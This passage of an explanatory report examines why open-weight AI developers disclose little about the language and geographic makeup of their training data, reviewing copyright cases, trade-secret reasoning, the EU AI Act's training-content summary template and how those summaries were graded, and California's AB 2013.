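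Errors in that kind of AI-assisted search are most likely to be omissions. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with their own team on six companies. The agent did well at finding scattered facts about how companies distribute and monitor their models. On data and other resources, it missed information on up to eight indicators per company and found extra information on at most one. They attribute the omissions to the need to read a few long documents closely. Islam and Zaman used a newer model and checked its work, so their error rate may be much lower.

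Data size has been marked inconsistently. The rules require a figure for each modality, such as tokens of text, number of images and hours of audio. Meta passed in the index with a single total for Llama 4's text and images combined. Google published token totals for every size of Gemma 3 but failed in the audit, probably because it did not separate text from images.

For multimodal models, the larger problem is what the indicators leave out. The language indicator covers only text, so it would include captions but not speech or the writing inside pictures. None of the 100 indicators covers where images or recordings came from, so a company could earn every point without naming any country shown in its photographs. The closest indicator is about which countries the company's data workers are located in.

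The choice of models narrows the evidence further. Islam and Zaman set out to study text models, and when a family included multimodal versions, they used the text or base model if they could identify it separately. The 2025 index scored Google's closed Gemini 2.5 rather than Gemma, and Alibaba's text-only Qwen 3. Of the five open-weight models in the index, only Llama 4 accepts images.

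## Why technical reports describe architecture more fully than data

Most technical reports for open-weight models explain, often in detail, how the developer removed duplicates, scored pages for quality and rewrote captions. They usually omit the data's proportions and the sites, archives and countries it came from. In Islam and Zaman's audit, about half of the open-weight entries explained their processing steps, but hardly any named their largest datasets or gave language shares. Reports cover architecture much better. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta 75% of the points for information about the model itself, but only 20% for data properties.

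Developers rarely explain these omissions. OpenAI was an exception in its 2023 report on GPT-4, a closed model, where it cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the architecture or how it built the dataset. Companies that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index gave Wan and colleagues other reasons. One didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Most explanations for the missing data details are therefore inferred from what companies publish, and a good explanation should also fit the companies that disclose more.

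### Released weights reveal the architecture

A weights file lists each block of parameters with its name and dimensions, and the code for running the model specifies how the blocks connect. An engineer can use these to work out the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and the design of the vision encoder. A developer that releases the weights therefore reveals little more by describing the architecture, but the files contain no comparable list of training data.

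The index scores fit this explanation. The five companies whose main models had open weights were the only ones to earn the point for a detailed description of the architecture. Six of the eight closed developers earned none of the four points for information about the model. Google disclosed more about the model when it released the weights. It earned none of those four points for its closed Gemini 2.5, but its report on the open-weight Gemma 4 gives even the size of the audio encoder in megabytes. Its disclosure of data proportions hardly differs between the two, since Gemini 2.5 earned no points for data properties and the Gemma 4 report describes the pre-training data in one sentence.

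This explains why developers describe the architecture, but not why they leave out so much about the data. They also publish some facts that nobody could find in the weights, such as Alibaba's token budget for each stage of Qwen3-VL's pre-training. The other explanations have to account for why a developer would publish those budgets but withhold each language's share of the data.

### Copyright suits over named sources

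In its February 2023 paper on Llama 1, Meta named two collections of books in the training data. Project Gutenberg contains public-domain books, while Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile, contained nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. That July, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint cited the company's description of the data. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 without naming the sources of its training data.

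Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 report before the suit, so the timing alone is weak evidence. An internal email made public during the case is stronger. In it, a Meta product director wrote that the company would not disclose its use of LibGen, another pirate library, for training.

Meta won the main ruling in that case. According to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, Judge Vince Chhabria decided in June 2025 that training Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He found the use highly transformative, and the authors had no evidence that it harmed the market for their books. They asked him in June 2026 to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). A separate case by the publisher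 Entrepreneur Media will be the first over Meta's alleged book piracy to reach trial, on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

Anthropic's case cost much more. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, which pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). An earlier judge had ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate sites. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gave 15 November as the latest expected date for the first payments.

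In late 2026, a developer that named a training source couldn't be sure how a court would treat it the next year, because the law was still unsettled. On 29 September, the Third Circuit issued the first American appeals ruling on AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court rejected Ross Intelligence's claim of fair use because Ross had used 2,243 summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing product. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to try its reasoning in pending suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

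Fear of copyright claims discourages developers from disclosing their data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a company may rationally break a disclosure law if the penalty would cost less than the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure could bring. Secrecy also makes claims harder to start. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 22% of artists reported that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure.

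These cases give developers a strong reason not to name sources, but hardly any reason to hide language shares. The Bartz ruling depended on where Anthropic got its files, and a plaintiff can use a dataset name such as Books3 to help prove that, but not the percentage of German in a corpus. Meta stopped naming its sources in the Llama 2 report but still published a table of languages there, with English at 89.7% and German, the next largest identified language, at 0.17%. Copyright doesn't explain why Meta dropped the table for Llama 3.1.

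Wan and colleagues argue that litigation can't explain the large differences between companies, because some disclose nearly everything under the same conditions. This argument is only partly convincing because the companies have different data. A company that licensed its books or used only public-domain works faces less legal risk in naming them. The differences could therefore reflect legal exposure as well as how much each company values transparency.

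Publishing a training set that contains private data could also expose a developer to serious legal and ethical problems, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). This is a good reason to withhold the data, but not to withhold a table of languages or countries.

### The mixture as a trade secret

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists protecting trade secrets and preventing others from copying a model as reasons for limited disclosure. Hohensinner and colleagues likewise attribute secrecy about data origins to economic and proprietary concerns.

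A good data mixture takes time and money to find. A developer typically trains many small models on different proportions of code, web text, images and languages, then uses the best mixture for the large model. A rival that knows the mixture can skip most of those experiments. Processing the data is also expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run.

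Rivals have used this information. Less than two months after Meta published Llama 1's data sources and the share of each, the American start-up Together and several partners released RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens that followed Meta's list.

A plausible reason for releasing a finished model but keeping its training recipe secret is that competitors overtake a model within months, while the developer can reuse the recipe for the next one. A rival can use the released weights to adapt the current model, but if it also had the recipe and enough computing power, it could build a competitor to the next.

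In *Sufficiently detailed*, a proposal for the EU's public summaries, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argue that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information about training data. They say people may have legitimate reasons to want this information, such as judging whether a model will serve users from different linguistic and cultural backgrounds equally well. A company could accept this and still object that disclosure would help its rivals.

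Overall language shares reveal very little about how a developer prepared and used its training data. A rival that reads IBM's figure for French still doesn't know which French sites IBM used, how it filtered them, or how often and when in training it repeated the text, so copying the percentage would save the rival almost no work.

The reply becomes weaker as the table becomes more detailed. Wang et al. and Pikabea et al. found that a small amount of well-placed data can noticeably improve a model's results in a language. A table showing every language's sampling weight at every stage could reveal findings like these. It would also be the most useful table for an auditor, so at that level of detail, protecting such findings conflicts with auditing the model.

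For the whole corpus, however, the trade-secret argument is weak. A rival could probably learn more about how Meta balanced Llama 3.1's abilities from the published split of its training mix by subject than from a breakdown of the multilingual part by language. The argument is even weaker for the mix of countries shown in images, unless a developer has carefully tuned that mix. It is strongest for exact weights by source, as RedPajama shows.

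Some companies may also withhold language shares to avoid embarrassment. A table of percentages like Llama 2's would look bad beside a claim to support dozens of languages, even if the model worked well in them because of transfer from English. This motive is speculative, but it would fit a company that advertises the number of languages its model supports and omits their shares of the training data.

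### Synthetic data from rivals' models

A developer may also have used a competitor's model to write captions or answers for its training data. Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, even though customers own that output under the same terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI could enforce the ban through copyright, because courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover a model's output or weights. Still, a company that had broken the terms would have little reason to publish the evidence.

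If this were a common reason for silence, developers would name the models they were free to use and be vague about the others. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL report fits that pattern, because it names some of the company's own models but not the "strong reasoning model" it also mentions. That model could belong to a competitor, but it could just as well be an unreleased Alibaba model.

NVIDIA's long list of the models used to generate Nemotron's synthetic data shows that a developer can disclose such models in detail when it chooses to. The list includes some models from OpenAI, but this isn't evidence that NVIDIA broke any terms, because OpenAI has also released open-weight models under a permissive licence.

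Alibaba and DeepSeek also disclosed some of this information, since both earned the index's point for naming the models from which theirs derive. But a company could name one such model and omit another without the scorers noticing. The use of rivals' models could explain gaps only in the account of synthetic data, not the omission of figures such as the share of Hindi in a web crawl.

### Little credit for data work, and figures nobody has counted

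Researchers used to get little credit for data work. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They found that organisations undervalued data work and rewarded model development, even though poor data often caused serious failures later.

The low prestige of data work explains less now than it did in 2021. Many reports describe filtering and captioning at length, and large corpora such as FineWeb2 have their own research papers. A preference for describing methods may remain. Other researchers can reuse a clever filter and cite the paper that introduced it, whereas a count of languages brings its compilers little recognition.

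Some figures may be missing because nobody has calculated them, but this is unlikely for the languages of text, since developers of multilingual models commonly label documents by language to filter them. Meta had labelled Llama 3.1's data this way, so it could have published at least a rough breakdown by language.

Developers may well leave out the geographic origin of their images because they don't know it. A developer can remove duplicates, check captions and train a vision encoder without recording which country a photograph shows, and estimating the country takes extra work. Even the Apertus team, which set out to release everything, gave no breakdown of its images by country.

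Fully open models are the best test of whether secrecy explains missing disclosure, because their developers don't keep the data secret. All 14 fully open entries in Islam and Zaman's audit failed the language indicator, and copyright and competition can't explain those failures. The developers may not have counted the languages in their data, or may have expected readers to do it themselves.

Companies may also know less about individual items in their training data than outsiders assume. Warso and colleagues report that some developers have claimed they could not specify what personal data their training sets contained. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta may have withheld titles or had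 poor records of what it used, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### Customers, hardware sales and home country

IBM probably scored high largely because of its customers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal risk, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. IBM's advertising contrasts its Granite models with models "trained on pirated data". According to Stanford HAI, IBM was also the only company in the index to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

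This explanation fits the other companies that sell mainly to businesses less well. As a group, the four earned about five times as many points for data, computing and other resources as the rest. But Amazon, one of the four, earned only two of the 12 points for data acquisition and none for data properties. AI21 Labs earned 11 points for acquisition and also none for properties. AI21 Labs' customers may ask about rights to the data but not about the languages in it, in which case the company in Nairobi, which needs to know the share of Swahili, would be an unusual customer.

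NVIDIA has a different commercial reason to be open. It sells the chips that other companies use for training, so it can benefit when they copy its methods. This fits its lists of datasets and models, which go well beyond what Alibaba or Google published. The commercial motive doesn't explain why NVIDIA declined to take part in the index or left much of Nemotron's data unidentified. Legal risk may explain part of this. NVIDIA had stated on the Hugging Face pages for earlier models that it trained them on the Pile, the dataset that included Books3, and in 2024 three authors sued it over those models.

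Companies that sell computing power aren't always open about their training data. Alibaba benefits when customers run Qwen on its cloud services, but free weights are enough to attract those customers.

The explanations also imply different patterns of disclosure across countries. If copyright were the main cause, Chinese companies with little business in the United States should disclose more than American ones, because American courts have less power over them, but the index doesn't show this. DeepSeek earned two of the 12 data acquisition points, the same as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. The median for the nine American companies was three. If developers were mainly hiding the use of American rivals' models, Chinese companies should disclose especially little about synthetic data, but NVIDIA's list and Alibaba's vague wording are too little evidence to show a national pattern.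 If competition were the main cause, companies should be similarly secretive everywhere, which fits the scores better.

European developers should find it somewhat safer to name their sources. As Warso and colleagues explain, EU law allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. A company that respected opt-outs would therefore have less to fear from disclosure than one that ignored them. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, earned no points for data acquisition or data properties. The Swiss developers of Apertus published their sources, licences and filters, but they are public institutions with no commercial product to protect. There are too few European developers to separate the effect of the law from the effect of who owns the model.

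## The European Union's mandatory summary of training content

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers write this summary on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The template has a field for languages and another for regional features, but a provider can complete both without giving any language's share of the data or saying where any image came from.

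### Who has to publish a summary, and when

The duty covers any general-purpose model placed on the EU market, including those from American and Chinese companies. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some other duties, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that they still need a summary. According to Recital 104 of the Act, this is because an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Google must therefore publish a summary for Gemma 4 even though anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

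Providers must publish the summary by the day of release for models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025. For older models, such as Google's Gemma 3, they have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps in the summary if they explain that the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with hardly any revenue. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

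A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider has to describe only the data it added. It also names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one. That summary may contain most of the information about the training data, but the original developer may never have published one.

### Filling in the template

Suppose a company has trained a model on 12 trillion tokens of text, 800 million images and 50,000 hours of speech. In the summary, it identifies itself and the model, then ticks one of three size bands for each modality.

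| Modality | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The company ticks the largest band for text and the middle band for images and speech. The bands are so broad that the upper limit of the middle one is 10,000 times its lower limit for text and 1,000 times for images. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni uses the same middle band for audio and video. A provider may give a more exact figure. For example, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5.

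The company then describes the types of content in each modality, such as press articles or social media images, and gives the date of its newest data. These answers all cover training as a whole, from pre-training to post-training, with no breakdown by stage.

In the next part, on sources, the company has to name and link to every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in a given modality. If its public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, it has to name only those with more than 300 billion. A Swahili corpus of 5 billion tokens would fall under a general description of the other public datasets, where the company doesn't have to mention the language. Small speech datasets are more likely to be named, because the totals for speech are smaller. If all of the company's 50,000 hours of speech were public, a 2,000-hour collection would be 4% of the total,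 and the company would have to name it.

The company can say much less about data it licensed from rights holders, stating only whether it has such licences and for which modalities. The European Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the contracts because they signed them, but this doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the licensed photographs came from Europe or Africa. The company names other private datasets only if they are publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms, including their languages where applicable.

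A company that scraped training data from the web must name its crawlers and state their purpose, how they treated paywalls and opt-outs, and when they ran. It must also list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domain names, whichever is lower.

A complete domain list could be the best evidence of cultural sourcing in the summary. A reader could look for Kenyan newspapers on it or count the domains ending in .in. The list would still favour countries with large websites, and it covers only what the provider scraped or had someone scrape for it. A company that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a single public dataset and doesn't have to list any of the sites in it.

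The company also states whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other products, and describes those products in general terms. For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and gives some information about any others it used, including its own unreleased models.

The synthetic data section explicitly leaves out AI models that "clean or enrich" data, and the Commission gives writing text descriptions of images as an example. This is a serious omission for multimodal models, because a developer could replace the Hindi alt text of millions of pictures with machine-written English captions without reporting it in that section.

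The company also describes any other sources, such as books it scanned or examples its annotators wrote. It then explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

### The fields for languages and regions

In the language field, providers describe "the languages covered by the training data", particularly the EU's 24 official languages. The instructions give text, video and speech as examples. Providers are not asked for each language's share of the data, a unit of counting or separate lists for each modality.

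As a result, two very different datasets can produce the same answer. Two developers that each trained on 10 trillion tokens could tick the same size band and list Hindi, even if one used 500 billion tokens of Hindi and the other used 5 billion. A company that used Japanese text but only English captions could list both languages without saying which modality contained each. The field is even less useful to the company in Nairobi that needs to know about Swahili, because it focuses on EU languages.

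The regional field is weaker still, because providers describe other characteristics of the data, such as "national/regional or demographic specificities", only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A developer that never recorded where its images came from can honestly say that the information isn't readily available, so it has less to disclose than one that kept records.

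In the section on scraped data, providers should give a comprehensive description of the content, "including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics", with no exception for information they don't have to hand. This request doesn't extend to ready-made public datasets, so a developer that scraped a million photographs itself should describe their geography but could omit it if it had downloaded the same photographs as a public dataset.

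These fields do not serve one of the notice's aims well. The European Commission writes that information about training data may help companies that build on a model assess the data's diversity and, if necessary, take measures to respect language and cultural diversity. But under the same notice, providers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". A company can therefore use a list of languages to see which ones are missing from the data, but not which ones are scarce.

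The Commission had legal reasons for this compromise. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and should take account of trade secrets. The Commission decided to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. This works reasonably well for copyright, where the names of sources matter most, but badly for assessing diversity, which depends mainly on how much of the data each category makes up.

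Trade secrets are also a weak reason to leave out each language's overall share of the training data. The Commission already has developers report the size of their data in broad bands, which avoids revealing their training recipes. Bands for each language's share, such as under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and over 1%, would have revealed little more.

Providers can disclose more than the template requires, and most parts of it have a box for additional comments. The Polish project SpeakLeash used one in its summary for Bielik, a text model. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the project described the data's focus on Polish and EU law and administration, and mentioned Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

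### What providers have written about languages

The larger commercial providers have mostly given less detail than SpeakLeash. The table gives the language answers from summaries by the Swiss National AI Institute, NVIDIA, Mistral and MiniMax, and from Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4.

| Model | Answer in the language field | Languages named | Shares given |
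|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | More than 1,000 languages, in 1,782 combinations of language and script | None | None |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | A list of languages in the pre-training data | 20 | None |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL | "A variety of languages", with examples | 10 | None |
| Gemma 4 | "A breadth of languages, including EU official languages" | None | None |
| Ministral 3 (3B and 8B) | Multilingual, with "broad representation of official EU languages" | None | None |
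| MiniMax M3 | "English coverage and other languages from around the world" | English | None |

NVIDIA's list for Nemotron 3 and 3.5 is the most specific. It includes 12 of the 24 official EU languages, as well as Hindi, Arabic and Thai, but not Swahili. The list covers only pre-training data, and the same summary applies to several text models and to the multimodal Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, so the list doesn't show which languages appear in Omni's captions or speech.

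The list may not be complete even for text. NVIDIA names FineWeb2, a corpus with more than 1,000 languages, among its large public datasets. It may have used only the parts in the 20 languages on the list, but it doesn't say so, even though providers are asked in the template how they selected parts of a dataset. The company in Nairobi can't conclude from the list that the model wasn't trained on any Swahili.

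Google says it trained its models "to work with" many languages, which describes the languages the models support rather than those in the training data. It is also unclear whether "EU official languages" means all 24. If it does, a buyer knows that the data includes some Maltese, but the amount could be tiny.

The Apertus answer is the most useful in practice, although it looks vague on its own. The Swiss National AI Institute states that the amount of data in each language follows its natural frequency on the web, and links to the datasets, so a researcher can measure the shares. Languages that are rare on the web are therefore also rare in the data. The count of 1,782 combinations comes from FineWeb2's automatic labels, which are less reliable for these languages.

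In their published answers for Apertus, Nemotron, Gemma and Ministral, none of these providers used the regional field to describe regions. The Swiss team wrote about licences and filtering. NVIDIA listed subjects such as law and medicine for Nemotron 3 and left the field blank for the older Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL. Google described the kinds of media and post-training data it used. Mistral wrote that it had curated the data to improve the model's abilities.

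DeepSeek's (2026) technical documentation for its text model V4 is vaguer about the data than any of these summaries. It explains the model's attention mechanism and optimiser and divides the pre-training data into public and licensed material, but it doesn't name any languages or datasets or give the amount of data.

The summaries contain some facts that the providers' technical reports omit. Google disclosed that it used its Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data for Gemma 4. It also wrote that it trains AI models on data from its products, including chats with its Gemini apps, although that statement is about its models in general, not Gemma 4 specifically.

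The disclosure about Gemini 3 also casts doubt on the date Google gave for its newest data, which was Gemma 4's "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), so some of the synthetic data is almost certainly newer than the cutoff. A knowledge cutoff indicates how recent a model's facts are, so an auditor can't rely on it to determine when the company stopped collecting data.

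NVIDIA named two scraped domains, github.com and youtube.com. These would make up the top 10% only if NVIDIA had scraped about twenty domains, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same summary that its crawlers collected "large-scale web text". Google named no domains but wrote that the most relevant ones included educational, government, legal and research sites.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

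The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects public summaries and grades them. Its researchers divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider named its crawlers. They score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiply it by a weight from 1 to 25. They leave out questions that don't apply, so a company that used no synthetic data loses no points for skipping those fields.

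The scores produce one grade for transparency, which reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and another for usefulness, which reflects how easily people can find the document, understand it and act on it. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 60% a C+ and 50% a C, and anything below 25% is an F. The lab describes a C as "marginal" and considers a summary with that grade neither transparent nor useful.

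Language disclosure counts for little in these grades. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives each of the five questions on the language field a weight of 6, compared with 20 for each question on large public datasets and 25 for each one on the domain list. One question covers whether the provider listed the languages or only gave their number, but none covers each language's share of the data. This omission is reasonable because the test is based on the template, which doesn't ask for shares either. However, a buyer can't take a high grade as a sign that the summary describes the data's language distribution.

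The grades also don't establish whether the answers are true, because Blankvoort and colleagues generally assume that a provider's statements are accurate unless they find a contradiction. They chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they had not tested the method with providers, rights holders or regulators. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, with no recorded disagreements, but two people did not score each document independently.

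Because the method skips questions that don't apply, companies that license all their data can score well with short answers. Bria AI, which says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, received 87.0% for transparency and 94.7% for usefulness in the lab's first assessment. Using only licensed data may be good for rights holders, but the template requires companies to say very little about that data.

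### From five documents to eighty

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four public summaries, for Apertus, Bielik, Bria 3.2 and Hugging Face's small text model SmolLM3. They found none from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a Microsoft document on Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't mention the law. Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft had replied that it follows all laws on personal information.

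More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it scraped. Most named Common Crawl but didn't specify which edition, although the archive changes with each crawl. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

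By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. Only 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness, and 44 received a C or worse. The seven summaries with an A+ came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, all much smaller than the leading commercial developers.

The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. The two counts don't give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover many models. The lab calls the list of 46 preliminary, and it is probably incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen models are on neither list, although in August the lab named Alibaba among the Chinese companies whose summaries it couldn't find.

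| Open-weight model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax M3 | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Granite 4.1 Vision | No summary found | No summary found |

The order broadly matches what the providers disclosed elsewhere, with Apertus first and NVIDIA ahead of Google. The exception is IBM, which came first in the 2025 transparency index, but the lab found no summary for Granite 4.1 Vision or three other recent Granite releases. IBM may have published summaries that the lab missed. If it hasn't, its voluntary disclosures don't exempt it from the legal requirement.

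Small differences between grades mean little. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Google's summary 59.54% for transparency in August, about half a point short of a C+. The lab's *Minimax M3* gave MiniMax 48.89% for usefulness, just over a point short of a C. Both had moved up a grade by December, possibly by gaining no more than those margins.

The section scores are more informative than the overall grade. Gemma 4 received 72.5% for the transparency of its general information but only 6.9% for its public datasets, because Google described them by sector and named none. The second score is more useful than the overall C+ to a photographer who wants to know whether Google used a particular image collection.

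Apertus's transparency grade fell from A to B+ between versions. In the newer summary, the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but left out the follow-up answers, which probably lowered the grade. Some of the missing information is in the Apertus technical report, but the summary is supposed to give readers that information in one place.

### Replies, enforcement and revision

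Providers' early replies suggest that some were unsure what the law required. Blankvoort and colleagues cite January 2026 reporting by the news site Euractiv, in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral didn't respond. The researchers also contacted the four providers whose summaries they had graded, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. It accepted their criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

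The dates of the later summaries suggest that the prospect of enforcement affected their timing more than uncertainty did. Google placed Gemma 4 on the EU market in April 2026 but dated the first version of its summary 31 July, two days before the AI Office could begin enforcement. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in April and dated its first summary 10 August. If neither company had published an earlier version, both missed the deadline by more than three months. Uncertainty can't fully explain these delays, because the Commission published the template in July 2025 and four smaller developers had used it by January 2026.

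The law led some companies that had refused to disclose anything to publish summaries. Mistral's earlier position, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, was "We do not communicate on our training datasets." It now publishes summaries for several models, though the lab gives them only C grades. MiniMax says on its *Terms & Policy* page that it publishes its summary under Article 53(1)(d) to support customers who want to use the model in the EU. In August, the lab had found no summary from any other Chinese provider, but by December it had found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

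The AI Office is investigating whether providers comply, according to Euractiv reporting cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The lab's December page mentions the risk of fines but doesn't report any. The outcome will depend partly on how much detail the AI Office demands. According to the notice, the office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used particular works.

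Leaving out the domain list looks like the clearest breach, because the template gives an exact rule for it. Google's failure to name any large public dataset would be similarly hard to defend if it used datasets above the 3% threshold. An answer such as "a breadth of languages" is harder to judge. Google hasn't named the individual languages, but while providers must describe the languages in the data, the template doesn't explicitly require a complete list. The AI Office could insist on one under the existing wording. It would have much less basis for demanding percentages, since under the notice providers don't have to disclose the exact mix.

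The Commission would probably need a new template to require language shares. It has said it will revise the notice and template if necessary, based on experience and changes in technology and the market. It allowed for a first review before enforcement began, but at the end of May 2026 its website still offered the July 2025 version. The providers' summaries from July and August follow the same structure, and in December the lab was still offering the AI Office recommendations for a future revision.

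## Disclosure rules outside the EU and voluntary standards

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Developers can comply without naming any language or country. Some voluntary standards cover languages and countries more fully.

### Who has to publish under California's law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to companies, individuals and state or local agencies that build a generative AI system for public use or substantially modify one. They must post documentation on their websites before they make the system available to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. This requirement covers free and paid systems released since January 2022. The bill exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence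 systems available only to a federal entity.

The law has no general exemption for open-weight releases and no minimum company size, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A model that anyone in California can download for free therefore appears to fall under it, wherever its developer is based. The only support in the text for treating downloads differently is that the statute doesn't define "system" or "service", so a developer that publishes only weights might argue that a file is neither.

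The law is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the statute, fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify third-party models to check whether the law covers them, but Shen and colleagues read the final amendments as leaving the duty with the original developer even after a third party modifies the system. The enacted definition of "developer" still includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, which favours Goodwin's reading.

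Even if the law covers them, these companies have to document only the data "used by the developer". An American company that fine-tuned Qwen could probably describe only its own fine-tuning examples and leave the rest to Alibaba.

### The twelve topics

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. The developer must describe the data's sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose. The developer must also state whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information. Finally, the summary must cover whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data, when it collected and first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

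The statute's list includes neither language nor geography. For unlabelled data, the developer must describe the "general characteristics" of the data points. It could mention languages there, but "web text and images" would also be a general characteristic. Because the list is open-ended, California could argue that a multilingual model needs more, but it would have to explain how a table of languages fits into a summary that the statute calls high-level.

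The size requirement is also loose, because the statute doesn't define a data point. A developer with 800 million captioned images could report 800 million pairs, 1.6 billion separate items or several trillion tokens. The statute also allows a range instead of an exact figure. Since its definition of "training" includes testing and validation, the total could combine images the model learned from with images used only to test it.

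California's wording covers machine-written captions slightly better than the EU template, which leaves them out of its synthetic data section. In California, replacing alt text with new captions would plausibly count as modifying the dataset, so the developer would have to disclose the change and its purpose. The developer wouldn't have to name the captioning model or say that the new captions were all in English.

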